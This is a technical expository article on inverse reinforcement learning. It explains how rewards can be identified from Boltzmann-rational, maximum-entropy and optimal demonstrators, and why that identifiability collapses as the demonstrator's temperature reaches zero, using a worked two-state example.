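# How reward identifiability is lost as a Boltzmann demonstrator's temperature goes to zero

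## Rewards, demonstrators and temperature

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action a decision-maker can take in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse approach helps where examples of good behaviour are easier to obtain than a formula for it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, at Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists study much the same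 problem under the name dynamic discrete choice.

The demonstrator is the person or machine whose behaviour supplies the data. A demonstrator who makes the right kind of mistakes reveals more than one who makes none. Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between an option worth nothing and an option worth θ dollars, where θ might be 1, 2 or 10. A perfect demonstrator takes the money every time, whatever θ is, so an observer learns only that θ is positive. If the demonstrator instead makes mistakes less often when they cost more, the observer can infer θ from the mistake rate.

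Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved a general version of this. For arbitrarily long lists of candidate rewards, they constructed a problem with one state and two actions in which the perfect policy carries no information about which reward is true, while the noisy policy is enough to identify it. They also ran simulations on 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. After 30 steps of behaviour, a demonstrator with a well-chosen amount of noise led to better inferences than a perfect demonstrator. The result holds only if the learner knows how the noise works.

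Davidson and Marschak (1958) met this problem in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, where they wanted to measure a person's utilities from choice frequencies. They defined the utility difference between a and b as at least as large as the difference between c and d exactly when the person picks a over b at least as often as c over d. They took the idea from a maxim in the study of perception that differences which people notice equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Nearly everyone always takes six cents over five and $5000 over nothing, so the definition makes one cent worth as much as $5000, which Davidson and Marschak called "intuitively absurd". They excluded such cases by assuming that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and left the repair of the theory to others.

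### Values and value gaps

The usual formal setting is a finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ afterwards. It also has a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. (Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well, in which case r(s,a) stands for the average over next states.)

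Two functions summarise how good things can get. V*(s) is the largest expected discounted total that any policy can earn starting from s. Q*(s,a) is the total from taking a first and acting optimally ever after. They satisfy the Bellman equations:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′), summing over next states s′

V*(s) = the largest of the Q*(s,a) over actions a

The value gap of an action is how much lower its value is than that of the best action in the same state, Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

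An example with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "go", illustrates most of what follows. "Stay" always keeps the demonstrator in place, and "go" always switches states. The reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, and γ = 0.5.

In state 2 the best plan is to stay forever, which earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V*(2) = 2. In state 1 the best plan is to go, which gives no immediate reward and half of 2 from the next step on, so V*(1) = 1. The first Bellman equation then gives the values of the inferior actions. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is 0.5 less than going. Going from state 2 is also worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is 1.5 less than staying. The demonstrator's behaviour depends on these value gaps, which combine immediate and later reward. In state 1 neither action gives an immediate reward, so the gap comes entirely from later reward.

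### Three demonstrators

An optimal demonstrator uses only actions with a gap of zero:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Δ(s,a) = 0

A demonstrator that always takes a best action behaves deterministically unless actions tie for best, in which case it may mix among them in any proportion. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the version that gives every tied action positive probability, because this shows the observer the full set of best actions.

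A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses every action sometimes, and better actions exponentially more often:

π(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q*(s,b)/α), summing over all actions b

The number α > 0 is the temperature, and it sets the amount of randomness. Papers variously write it as λ, σ or τ, or use its inverse β or η. A very high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform. As α falls towards zero the probability piles up on the best action, or divides equally among the best actions if several tie. The formula has a handy consequence. The best action is exp(Δ/α) times as likely as an action with gap Δ, so an observer who knows α and both probabilities can recover the gap:

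Δ(s,a) = α · log( π(best action|s) / π(a|s) )

There is something slightly odd about this demonstrator. It ranks actions by Q*, which assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, and then at the next step it behaves noisily again. The maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator removes the inconsistency by treating randomness as part of its goal. It maximises expected discounted reward plus α times the entropy of its own choices, now and later, where entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the solution, which has the same exponential form with "soft" values in place of the optimal ones:

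Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α), summing over actions a

π(a|s) = exp( (Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)) / α )

A smoothed maximum replaces the maximum in the Bellman equations, which are otherwise unchanged. As α goes to zero, the smoothing disappears, and the soft values converge to V* and Q*.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people have a taste for entropy, and economists derive the same policy without assuming one. In their models, a person always picks the best action, but momentary likes and dislikes that the observer can't see change the value of each action. If those changes follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with scale α, the choice frequencies are exactly those of the MCE policy. On this reading, the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and α measures how much the hidden preferences vary. The mathematics of inference is the same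 either way. Economists needed a hidden component because a model without one predicts that everyone in the same recorded situation does the same thing, which real data contradict.

In the two-state example, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the worse action with these probabilities:

| Temperature α | State 1: "stay" (gap 0.5) | State 2: "go" (gap 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.047 |
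| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0 (optimal) | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature α falls, mistakes quickly become rare, and they do so much faster in state 2 than in state 1. Once they are rare, halving the temperature roughly squares their probability, as the step from α = 0.1 to α = 0.05 shows in both columns. Because the gap in state 2 is three times the gap in state 1, the probability in the right-hand column is close to the cube of the one to its left. At α = 0.5, an observer would soon see both kinds of mistake. At α = 0.1, mistakes still occur about once in 150 visits to state 1, but only about once in three million visits to state 2.

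At α = 0.5, the highest of these temperatures, the MCE demonstrator takes the worse action slightly more often than the other demonstrator, with probability 0.30 in state 1 and 0.055 in state 2. Its choices are more random in state 1, so the entropy bonus partly offsets that state's lower reward, and both soft gaps shrink by about 0.075. By α = 0.1, both demonstrators match the table to two significant figures.

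### Small temperatures and large rewards

Temperature has the same units as reward, and both noisy demonstrators' policies depend on the two only through the ratio r/α. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every Q* by ten, and a temperature ten times higher cancels the change. For the MCE demonstrator, dividing the soft equations by α gives equations for Q_soft/α in which the reward appears only as r/α.

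Lowering α at a fixed reward is therefore equivalent to enlarging the reward at a fixed α. A demonstrator with a reward of 1 for staying in state 2 and α = 0.1 behaves exactly like one with a reward of 10 and α = 1. Nearly deterministic behaviour may come from a low temperature or a large reward, and no amount of data from a single environment can distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues held the temperature at 0.01 in a small grid world and found that raising the payoff of both goals from 1 to 4 brought the noisy policy closer to the optimal one.

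The data therefore cannot determine both the scale of the reward and the temperature, so researchers have to fix one of them. Most assume that they know α. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the common convention but notes that real collections of demonstrations differ in how random they are. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a known temperature, and point out that if the assumed value is wrong, the learner sees a demonstrator with a rescaled reward. If the true temperature is half the assumed one, the inferred reward is twice the true reward.

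The alternative is to fix the size of the reward and estimate the temperature. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) do this for groups of demonstrators whose rewards and temperatures may both differ. They constrain every reward function to have length 1, so that fitted temperatures can be compared between groups. On 140 autumn migration tracks from 79 white storks, their selection criterion favoured four distinct rewards and three temperature levels. Without the constraint, a noisy stork could not be distinguished from one with little preference between destinations.

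### Identifiable and easy to estimate

A demonstrator's reward is identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would determine it, up to a stated class of harmless changes. It is easy to estimate if a realistic amount of data would give a close estimate. A reward must be identifiable to be estimated accurately, but an identifiable reward may still require more data than is realistic.

Cao and colleagues split the problem into two stages. An observer first estimates the policy, for instance from how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and then infers the reward from the policy. The observed frequencies converge on the true probabilities as the record grows. Identifiability concerns only the second stage, with the policy known exactly. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in this setting, both noisy policies determine the reward up to its shaping class (rewards with the same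 value gaps) at any positive temperature, whereas an optimal policy narrows the reward only to the feasible set, which contains every reward that would make the policy optimal. Their theorems assume infinite data, and they leave open how much information finite data sets contain about the reward.

Between the stages, the problem can be ill-conditioned, meaning that the data determine the answer in principle but small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. Villin and colleagues measure this by curvature, which is how strongly the policy responds when the reward changes in a given direction. No number of demonstrations reveals the part of the reward where the curvature is zero, and the learner needs a great many where it is positive but small.

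The table shows both situations. At α = 0.05 the log-odds formula gives the gap in state 2 exactly, because the best action is e³⁰ times as likely as the other and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. But an observer would see the worse action only about once in ten trillion visits to state 2. At α = 0 the demonstrator never takes the worse action, so a gap of 1.5 produces the same behaviour as a gap of 150.

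## What stochastic and optimal policies each reveal about the reward

Suppose an observer has watched an MCE demonstrator for long enough to know its policy exactly, and also knows the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Recovering the reward looks like one line of algebra. Taking logarithms in the policy formula gives α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s), and Q_soft(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. Therefore

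r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V_soft(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

The trouble is V_soft, which depends on the reward that the observer is trying to find. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy puts no restriction on it at all. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward has that policy as its MCE policy and v as its soft value function:

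r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

### Why any value function will do

The algebra above shows that every reward that produces the policy has this form. We still have to show that every choice of v gives a reward that produces the policy.

Moving the last term to the left-hand side gives r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) = α log π(a|s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is α times the logarithm of the sum over actions of the exponential of this quantity divided by α. That sum is exp(v(s)/α) times the sum of the probabilities π(a|s), which is 1, so the right-hand side equals v(s). The chosen v therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward.

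It could still be the wrong solution, if the equation had more than one. Cao and colleagues rule this out by looking at the difference between the true soft value and v, divided by α. Call it h(s). It satisfies

exp(h(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp( γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) )

At the state where h is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms, none of which exceeds exp(γ max h), so max h ≤ γ max h. Since γ < 1, this implies max h ≤ 0. The same argument at the state where h is smallest shows that min h ≥ 0. So h is zero everywhere, and v is the true soft value function.

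The two-state example makes this concrete. At α = 0.5, the MCE demonstrator stays in state 1 with probability 0.30 and goes from state 2 with probability 0.055. Each row below starts from a different choice of v and gives a reward that produces exactly this policy:

| v(1), v(2) | "Stay" in 1 | "Go" in 1 | "Stay" in 2 | "Go" in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.60 | −0.18 | −0.03 | −1.45 |
| 0, 2 | −0.60 | −1.18 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
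| 1.21, 2.06 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the true reward. In the middle row, the reward for staying in state 1 is 0.58 higher than the reward for going, but the demonstrator still goes 70% of the time because state 2's value is 2 higher than state 1's. In the top row, every state has the same value, so the future doesn't affect the demonstrator's choice, and the reward is α log π(a|s). Cao and colleagues point out that many methods in the maximum-entropy family implicitly choose the top row's reward. In these methods, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted demonstrator.

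With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in a state sum to 1. This leaves |S| dimensions of the reward undetermined, one for each state. In the example, the reward has four entries and the policy supplies two independent probabilities, so two dimensions remain undetermined. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries and 100 dimensions remain undetermined.

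These free numbers arise when the demonstrator has no deadline. A demonstrator who must stop after a known number of steps changes its policy as the end approaches, and these changes reveal more about the reward. On the last step only immediate rewards matter, so the demonstrator's choices show how the immediate rewards for different actions in each state differ. One step earlier, the choices also depend on how much the next states are worth. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward does not change over time and the actions lead to sufficiently varied next states, the reward is identifiable up to a single constant. In the two-state example, two steps are enough. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability in deterministic environments. Everything below concerns the case without a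 deadline.

### Potential shaping and redistribution

The free part of Cao and colleagues' formula was already known as potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of states. Along a path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), then γ(−Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂)), and everything cancels in the full sum except −Φ(s₀). The value of every plan that starts in a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the plans keep their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Setting Φ = −v and averaging over next states turns the shaping term into v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), which is the free part of the formula.

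Skalse and colleagues consider rewards of the form r(s,a,s′), which may depend on the state an action leads to. This adds an ambiguity they call S′-redistribution, which is any change to the reward that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in either case. Rewards of 2 for one state and 0 for the other have the same expectation, as do rewards of 102 and −100, so a demonstrator who cares about expected total reward treats all three alike. S′-redistribution also permits any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen. Rewards of the form r(s,a) do not have this ambiguity because they do not depend on the next state.

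In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the Boltzmann-rational policy and the MCE policy each determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, given the environment and the temperature. They note that earlier work had characterised the ambiguity for optimal and MCE policies but not for Boltzmann-rational ones.

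For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator the proof goes through the value gaps. The most probable action in each state is the best one, and the log-odds formula from the previous section then gives the gap Δ(s,a) of every other action. By definition Q*(s,a) = V*(s) − Δ(s,a), and the Bellman equation gives r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′). Together,

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − Δ(s,a)

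where v is the optimal value function. The observer knows Δ and, once again, knows nothing about v. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state changes none of the choice probabilities there, which is why the policy never pins down the overall level of a state's value.

Both noisy demonstrators thus leave the same kind of ambiguity, but the observer has to know which one produced the data. The mistake rates of 0.30 and 0.055 in the example came from an MCE demonstrator with value gaps of 0.5 and 1.5. An observer who assumed the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational would infer gaps of 0.425 and 1.425 from the same rates, and would therefore infer a reward in a different shaping class.

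### The same partition at every positive temperature

Skalse and colleagues describe a data source by its invariance partition, which groups together rewards that cannot be distinguished from the data. For a noisy demonstrator, these groups are the shaping classes. A shaping class depends on the discount factor and the transition probabilities but not on the temperature α, so the partition is the same at α = 0.001 as at α = 10. If two rewards produce the same policy at one positive temperature, they do so at every positive temperature.

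Temperature affects only which policy goes with which class. At α = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes the mistake in state 2 with probability 0.047 if the gap is 1.5 and 0.039 if it is 1.6. At α = 0.05, the two probabilities are 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. They still differ, and the theorem makes the idealised assumption that the observer knows them exactly, so the demonstrator reveals as much about the reward at the lower temperature as at the higher one.

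### The rewards that make a policy optimal

An optimal demonstrator leaves far more open. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their condition compares each action with the policy itself. Let V^π(s) be the value of following the demonstrator's policy from s onwards, and Q^π(s,a) the value of taking a first and then following the policy. For rewards of the form r(s,a), the policy is optimal if and only if

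Q^π(s,a) = V^π(s) for every action the demonstrator takes

Q^π(s,a) ≤ V^π(s) for every action it does not take

No single departure from the policy may bring a gain. The set of rewards that meet these conditions is the feasible set.

In the two-state example, the optimal demonstrator goes from state 1 and stays in state 2. Following this policy is worth 2r(2,stay) in state 2, and r(1,go) + r(2,stay) in state 1. The conditions become

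r(1,stay) ≤ 0.5 r(1,go) + 0.5 r(2,stay)

r(2,go) ≤ 1.5 r(2,stay) − 0.5 r(1,go)

Under the true reward, these inequalities are 0 ≤ 0.5 and 0 ≤ 1.5. The difference between the two sides of each is the value gap of the unused action. An optimal demonstrator shows that both gaps are at least zero, but not how large they are. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) note in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* that watching an expert shows that the chosen action is optimal, but gives no way to judge how bad the other actions are.

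A deterministic policy reveals less about the reward than a stochastic one, but the observer needs less data to learn it. Metelli and colleagues bound the error in the recovered rewards by a term for the unknown policy and a term for the unknown transition probabilities. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the policy term vanishes once the observer has seen one action in each state, because further visits would show the same action.

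The inequalities always admit useless answers. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for every policy, and so does any constant. Another solution gives the same positive amount to the demonstrator's action in every state and zero to all other actions. (Cao and colleagues remark that any positive amounts will do, but they can't differ too much between states. With 100 for going from state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2, a demonstrator in state 2 would do better to leave and collect the 100.)

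Ng and Russell's original analysis used rewards that depend on the state alone. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition in matrix form, for each state s and each action a that the demonstrator does not take there:

(P_π(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π(s) and P_a(s) are the rows of next-state probabilities from state s under the demonstrator's action and under the alternative. P_π is the matrix of the demonstrator's rows, I is the identity matrix, and R lists the rewards of the states. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives each state's value under the demonstrator's policy. The inequality therefore requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as the alternative's. If it is strict for every state and every alternative action, the demonstrator's policy is the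 only optimal one.

With state-only rewards, the two conditions in the example reduce to R(2) ≥ R(1). Restricting rewards to states also limits which policies can be uniquely optimal. Staying in both states would be uniquely optimal only if R(1) > R(2) and R(2) > R(1), which is impossible. By contrast, with rewards of the form r(s,a), every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some reward.

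Ng and Russell called the abundance of solutions degeneracy and dealt with it by adding a preference among the feasible rewards. Their linear program finds the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its closest rivals. In Komanduru and Honorio's statement of it, the program maximises the sum over states of the smallest left-hand side of the inequality, minus a penalty λ times the total absolute reward, with each state's absolute reward capped at a chosen limit R_max. In the example, it maximises 2(R(2) − R(1)) − λ(|R(1)| + |R(2)|). If λ is below 2, the answer is R_max for state 2 and −R_max for state 1, whatever the true rewards were. If λ is above 2, the answer is zero for both. Komanduru and Honorio's own method finds the smallest reward whose left-hand sides are all at least 1. Both methods take only the direction of the inequality from the data, so the reward's magnitude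 depends on the user's settings.

### One formula for both kinds of demonstrator

Metelli and colleagues also turned the inequalities into an explicit recipe for every feasible reward:

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − g(s,a)

Here v is any function of states, and g is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or positive for all others. The first part is shaping again. The Bellman equation implies that v is the value function and g is the value gap. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a counterpart for finite-horizon problems, where v and g can change from step to step.

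This is the same formula as for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with g in place of Δ. In both cases v is free, but the noisy policy determines every gap exactly, while the optimal policy determines only which gaps are zero. Knowing the range of the reward helps a little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) notes that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the example.

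Skalse and colleagues arrive at nearly the same set from a different direction. They define an optimality-preserving transformation as a change from one reward to another, r′, for which some function Ψ of states satisfies

E[ r′(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal under the original reward. Some action is optimal in every state, so Ψ(s) equals the largest of the left-hand sides over actions. That is the Bellman equation for r′, which has only one solution, so Ψ must be the optimal value function of r′, and the actions that reach equality are its optimal actions. An optimal policy determines the reward up to these transformations and no further. Writing v for Ψ and g for the difference between the two sides gives the recipe above, except that g is now strictly positive for every action outside the optimal set.

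The difference between "zero or positive" and "strictly positive" comes from an assumption about ties. The demonstrator in Skalse and colleagues' work takes each tied action some of the time, so an action it never takes must be worse. Without that assumption, an unused action might be just as good as the one the demonstrator took. The zero reward then fits any behaviour, so it belongs to every policy's feasible set, and these sets no longer divide the possible rewards into separate groups.

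Skalse and colleagues must also assume that an optimal demonstrator's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, the demonstrator could in principle encode its entire reward function in the decimal digits of the proportion in which it mixes two tied actions.

### How large the two sets are

If each state has one best action, the set of rewards consistent with an optimal policy has full dimension, |S||A|. Changing every entry of such a reward slightly also changes the gaps slightly, and the policy stays the same as long as the gaps stay positive. In the example, all entries of the true reward can move up or down at once, each by any amount less than 0.25, without changing the optimal policy. The rewards that share a noisy policy have dimension |S|. In the example, they form a two-dimensional plane in a four-dimensional space, and any change that leaves the plane changes the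 noisy policy.

If we draw the four entries of the example's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the resulting reward has a 28.5% chance of giving the same optimal policy as the true reward, but zero chance of giving the same noisy policy.

The set for the optimal policy does not contain the zero reward, since under zero reward all actions tie. Multiplying a reward by a positive number scales all its gaps by that number and doesn't change the optimal actions, so the true reward can be scaled arbitrarily close to zero without leaving the set. The zero reward therefore lies in the closure of the set.

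Each additional optimal action in a state forces one more gap to be exactly zero, which removes one dimension from the set of compatible rewards. If all actions tie in all states, every gap is zero, and only shaped versions of the zero reward remain. This is the only case in which an optimal demonstrator reveals as much as a noisy one.

### A point and a quadrant

The ambiguity from shaping is common to both kinds of demonstrator, so it helps to divide it out and compare what is left. In the two-state example, let d₁ be the value of going from state 1 minus the value of staying there, and let d₂ be the value of staying in state 2 minus the value of going. Each is a signed value gap, positive when the same action is better as under the true reward. Shaping classes correspond one-to-one with points (d₁, d₂) in the plane, and the true reward is at (0.5, 1.5).

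A noisy demonstrator gives the observer this point. At any positive temperature, the log-odds in state 1 give d₁ and the log-odds in state 2 give d₂. (The MCE demonstrator's log-odds give soft gaps instead, and these determine the same point through the soft Bellman equations.)

An optimal demonstrator who leaves state 1 and stays in state 2 shows only that d₁ and d₂ are both positive. Every point in that quadrant of the plane fits this behavior, including the true point (0.5, 1.5), (0.001, 1000) and (1000, 0.001). The observer therefore loses more than the overall scale of the reward. Under the true reward, a mistake in state 2 is three times as bad as a mistake in state 1, but the observer cannot tell from the optimal policy which mistake is worse.

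The other optimal policies carve up the rest of the plane:

| Best actions | Number of groups | Shape in the plane | Dimension of the set of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each state | 4 | Quadrant | 4 |
| One in one state, a tie in the other | 4 | Half of an axis | 3 |
| A tie in both states | 1 | The origin | 2 |

A noisy demonstrator divides the rewards into a continuum of groups, one for each point in the plane, while an optimal demonstrator divides them into only nine. Each shaping class lies wholly inside one of the nine groups because all its rewards have the same value gaps and thus the same best actions. An observer who knows a noisy policy and its temperature can therefore work out what an optimal demonstrator would do, but cannot work out the noisy policy from the optimal demonstrator's behavior.

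In each state, the set of best actions can be any nonempty set of actions, which gives 2^|A| − 1 possibilities. The sets in different states are independent, since setting v = 0 and choosing a suitable g produces any combination. An optimal policy therefore separates rewards into (2^|A| − 1)^|S| groups. With two states and two actions, there are 3² = 9 groups, and identifying one of them takes about 3.2 bits.

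In practice an observer usually learns less than that. Exact ties have zero probability if the reward comes from a continuous distribution, such as the normal one above, so only the four quadrants matter. Their probabilities are 28.5%, 28.5%, 29.6% and 13.4%, and the optimal policy conveys 1.94 bits on average. For a problem with 100 states and four actions, the upper limit is about 391 bits with ties and 200 without. A noisy policy in the same problem determines 300 real numbers, each to unlimited precision.

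### Watching behaviour from a fixed starting point

All of this assumes the observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. Someone who only watches the demonstrator act learns only about the states it visits, and the two kinds of demonstrator also differ in which states those are.

The noisy demonstrators take every action with some probability, so they eventually reach every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited trajectories from either of them determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and arbitrary changes to the rewards on transitions that no behaviour could reach from the starting states. This last ambiguity matters little, because the demonstrator would never collect those rewards. If the example had a third state with no way into it, for instance, the observer would learn nothing about the rewards there.

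An optimal demonstrator may avoid states that it could easily reach. If the demonstrator in the example starts in state 2, it stays there forever, and the observer never sees what it would do in state 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a broader version of their result on optimal policies that covers this situation. In this version, the set of best actions must match the data in the states the demonstrator visits and can be anything elsewhere.

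The rewards in unvisited states are then almost unconstrained, but changing them can require changes to the rewards in visited states. Suppose an observer proposes that staying in state 1 gives a reward of 10. State 1 would then have a value of 20, and a demonstrator in state 2 could get half of that, 10, by moving there on its next step. The real demonstrator stays in state 2 for a total of 2, so the proposal fits its behaviour only if moving from state 2 to state 1 has an immediate reward below −8.

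The observer now knows only that d₂ is positive, so the possible values in the plane of signed gaps fill a half-plane instead of a quadrant. Three of the nine groups have merged into one, leaving seven. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at α = 0.5 that starts in the same place reaches state 1 after about 21 steps on average, and its trajectories still identify the single point (0.5, 1.5).

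## Why identifiability jumps at zero temperature

As a demonstrator's temperature falls to zero, its policy gradually approaches an optimal policy. But the information that the exact policy gives about the reward stays the same at every positive temperature, then drops abruptly at zero.

Reward identifiability jumps at zero temperature much as multiplication becomes irreversible only when the multiplier reaches 0. Anyone who knows the multiplier can undo a multiplication by 0.001 or 0.000001, but not a multiplication by 0. The argument below makes this precise for rewards. It follows from the formula of Cao and colleagues, the partitions of Skalse and colleagues, and two recent sets of convergence theorems.

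### The policies converge

The entropy of a choice among |A| actions lies between 0 and log|A|, so the MCE demonstrator's entropy bonus is at most α log|A|/(1−γ) over the whole future. The demonstrator could also follow a deterministic optimal policy, which earns V* and has no entropy. Its soft value therefore lies in a narrow band:

V*(s) ≤ V_soft(s) ≤ V*(s) + α log|A| / (1−γ)

In the two-state example, the band has width 1.39α. At α = 0.5, the width is 0.69, and the soft values are 1.21 and 2.06, compared with optimal values of 1 and 2. At α = 0.1, the width is 0.14, but the soft value in state 1 exceeds the optimal value by only 0.0007.

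*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind in a more general setting, where the demonstrator's objective penalizes departures from a reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the soft values in that setting differ from the ones above only by the constant α log|A|/(1−γ), and the demonstrator behaves identically.

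The band also limits how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. The soft value of an action exceeds Q* by at most γ times the width of the band, and V_soft is at least V*. Putting both into the policy formula gives

π(a|s) ≤ |A|^(γ/(1−γ)) · exp(−Δ(s,a)/α)

The factor in front of the exponential does not depend on α (it is 2 in the example), and the exponential goes to zero for every action with a positive value gap. The same bound holds for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with a factor of 1. In the limit, both demonstrators choose only among the best actions.

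*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that the reward the MCE demonstrator loses by acting randomly shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ_min/α) as α goes to zero, where Δ_min is the smallest positive value gap. It also proves a lower bound that matches this rate up to a power of 1/α. Earlier estimates only showed the loss shrinking in proportion to α. In the example at α = 0.1, an estimate of the older kind allows a loss of up to 0.14, while the actual loss from state 1 is about 0.003.

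### Which optimal policy, when actions tie

If several actions tie for best, there are many optimal policies, and the two noisy demonstrators approach different ones as the temperature goes to zero. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives tied actions equal probability at every temperature, so it does the same in the limit. Jhaveri et al. and Müller and Cayci both prove that, in a finite problem, the MCE demonstrator approaches the optimal policy with the largest discounted entropy. This policy favours actions that lead to more ties later.

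Suppose γ = 0.9 and a demonstrator has two equally valuable choices, left and right. Going left gives it two optimal actions at every later step, while going right gives it only one. Going left therefore adds log 2 of entropy at each later step, for a discounted total of 9 log 2. As the temperature goes to zero, the demonstrator's odds of going left rather than right approach 2⁹ = 512 to 1.

Entropy still affects the odds between tied actions as its weight α goes to zero. It changes the soft values only by an amount proportional to α, but the policy formula divides those values by α, so the effect on the odds stays the same size. Jhaveri and colleagues remove this effect by calculating the soft values at a much lower temperature than the one at which the demonstrator chooses. The limiting policy is then uniform over the tied actions, as in the Boltzmann-rational case.

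They also estimated the ordinary MCE limit by simulation, in a three-state problem with two actions and γ = 0.9, and describe the estimated policy as collapsing onto one of two tied actions. The exact limit cannot collapse completely, because the band for the soft values implies that every best action has probability at least |A|^(−1/(1−γ)), which here is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The results of Müller and Cayci likewise imply that every tied action keeps a positive probability. In the left-or-right example, the demonstrator still goes right once in 513 visits, a frequency that would be easy to mistake for zero.

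The odds of 512 to 1 carry no information about the reward beyond what the sets of best actions carry. Either limit policy can be computed from the set of best actions in each state, the transition probabilities and the discount factor alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computable from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object is, so the limit policy is at least as ambiguous as the sets of best actions. It is no more ambiguous, because it gives every best action a positive probability and an observer can therefore read the sets off the policy. The limit of either noisy demonstrator is thus an optimal demonstrator of the kind covered by their theorem on optimal policies.

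### A single choice between two actions

The jump already appears in the smallest possible problem, with one state, two actions and no future. Let d be the value of the first action minus the value of the second. At temperature α, the demonstrator takes the first action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/α))

The probability p is a sigmoid function of d. It strictly increases with d, so each value of p comes from exactly one value of d, α log(p/(1−p)). Lowering α makes the curve steeper near d = 0 and flatter elsewhere. As α goes to zero, the curve becomes a step, with p equal to 0 if d is negative, ½ if d is zero and 1 if d is positive.

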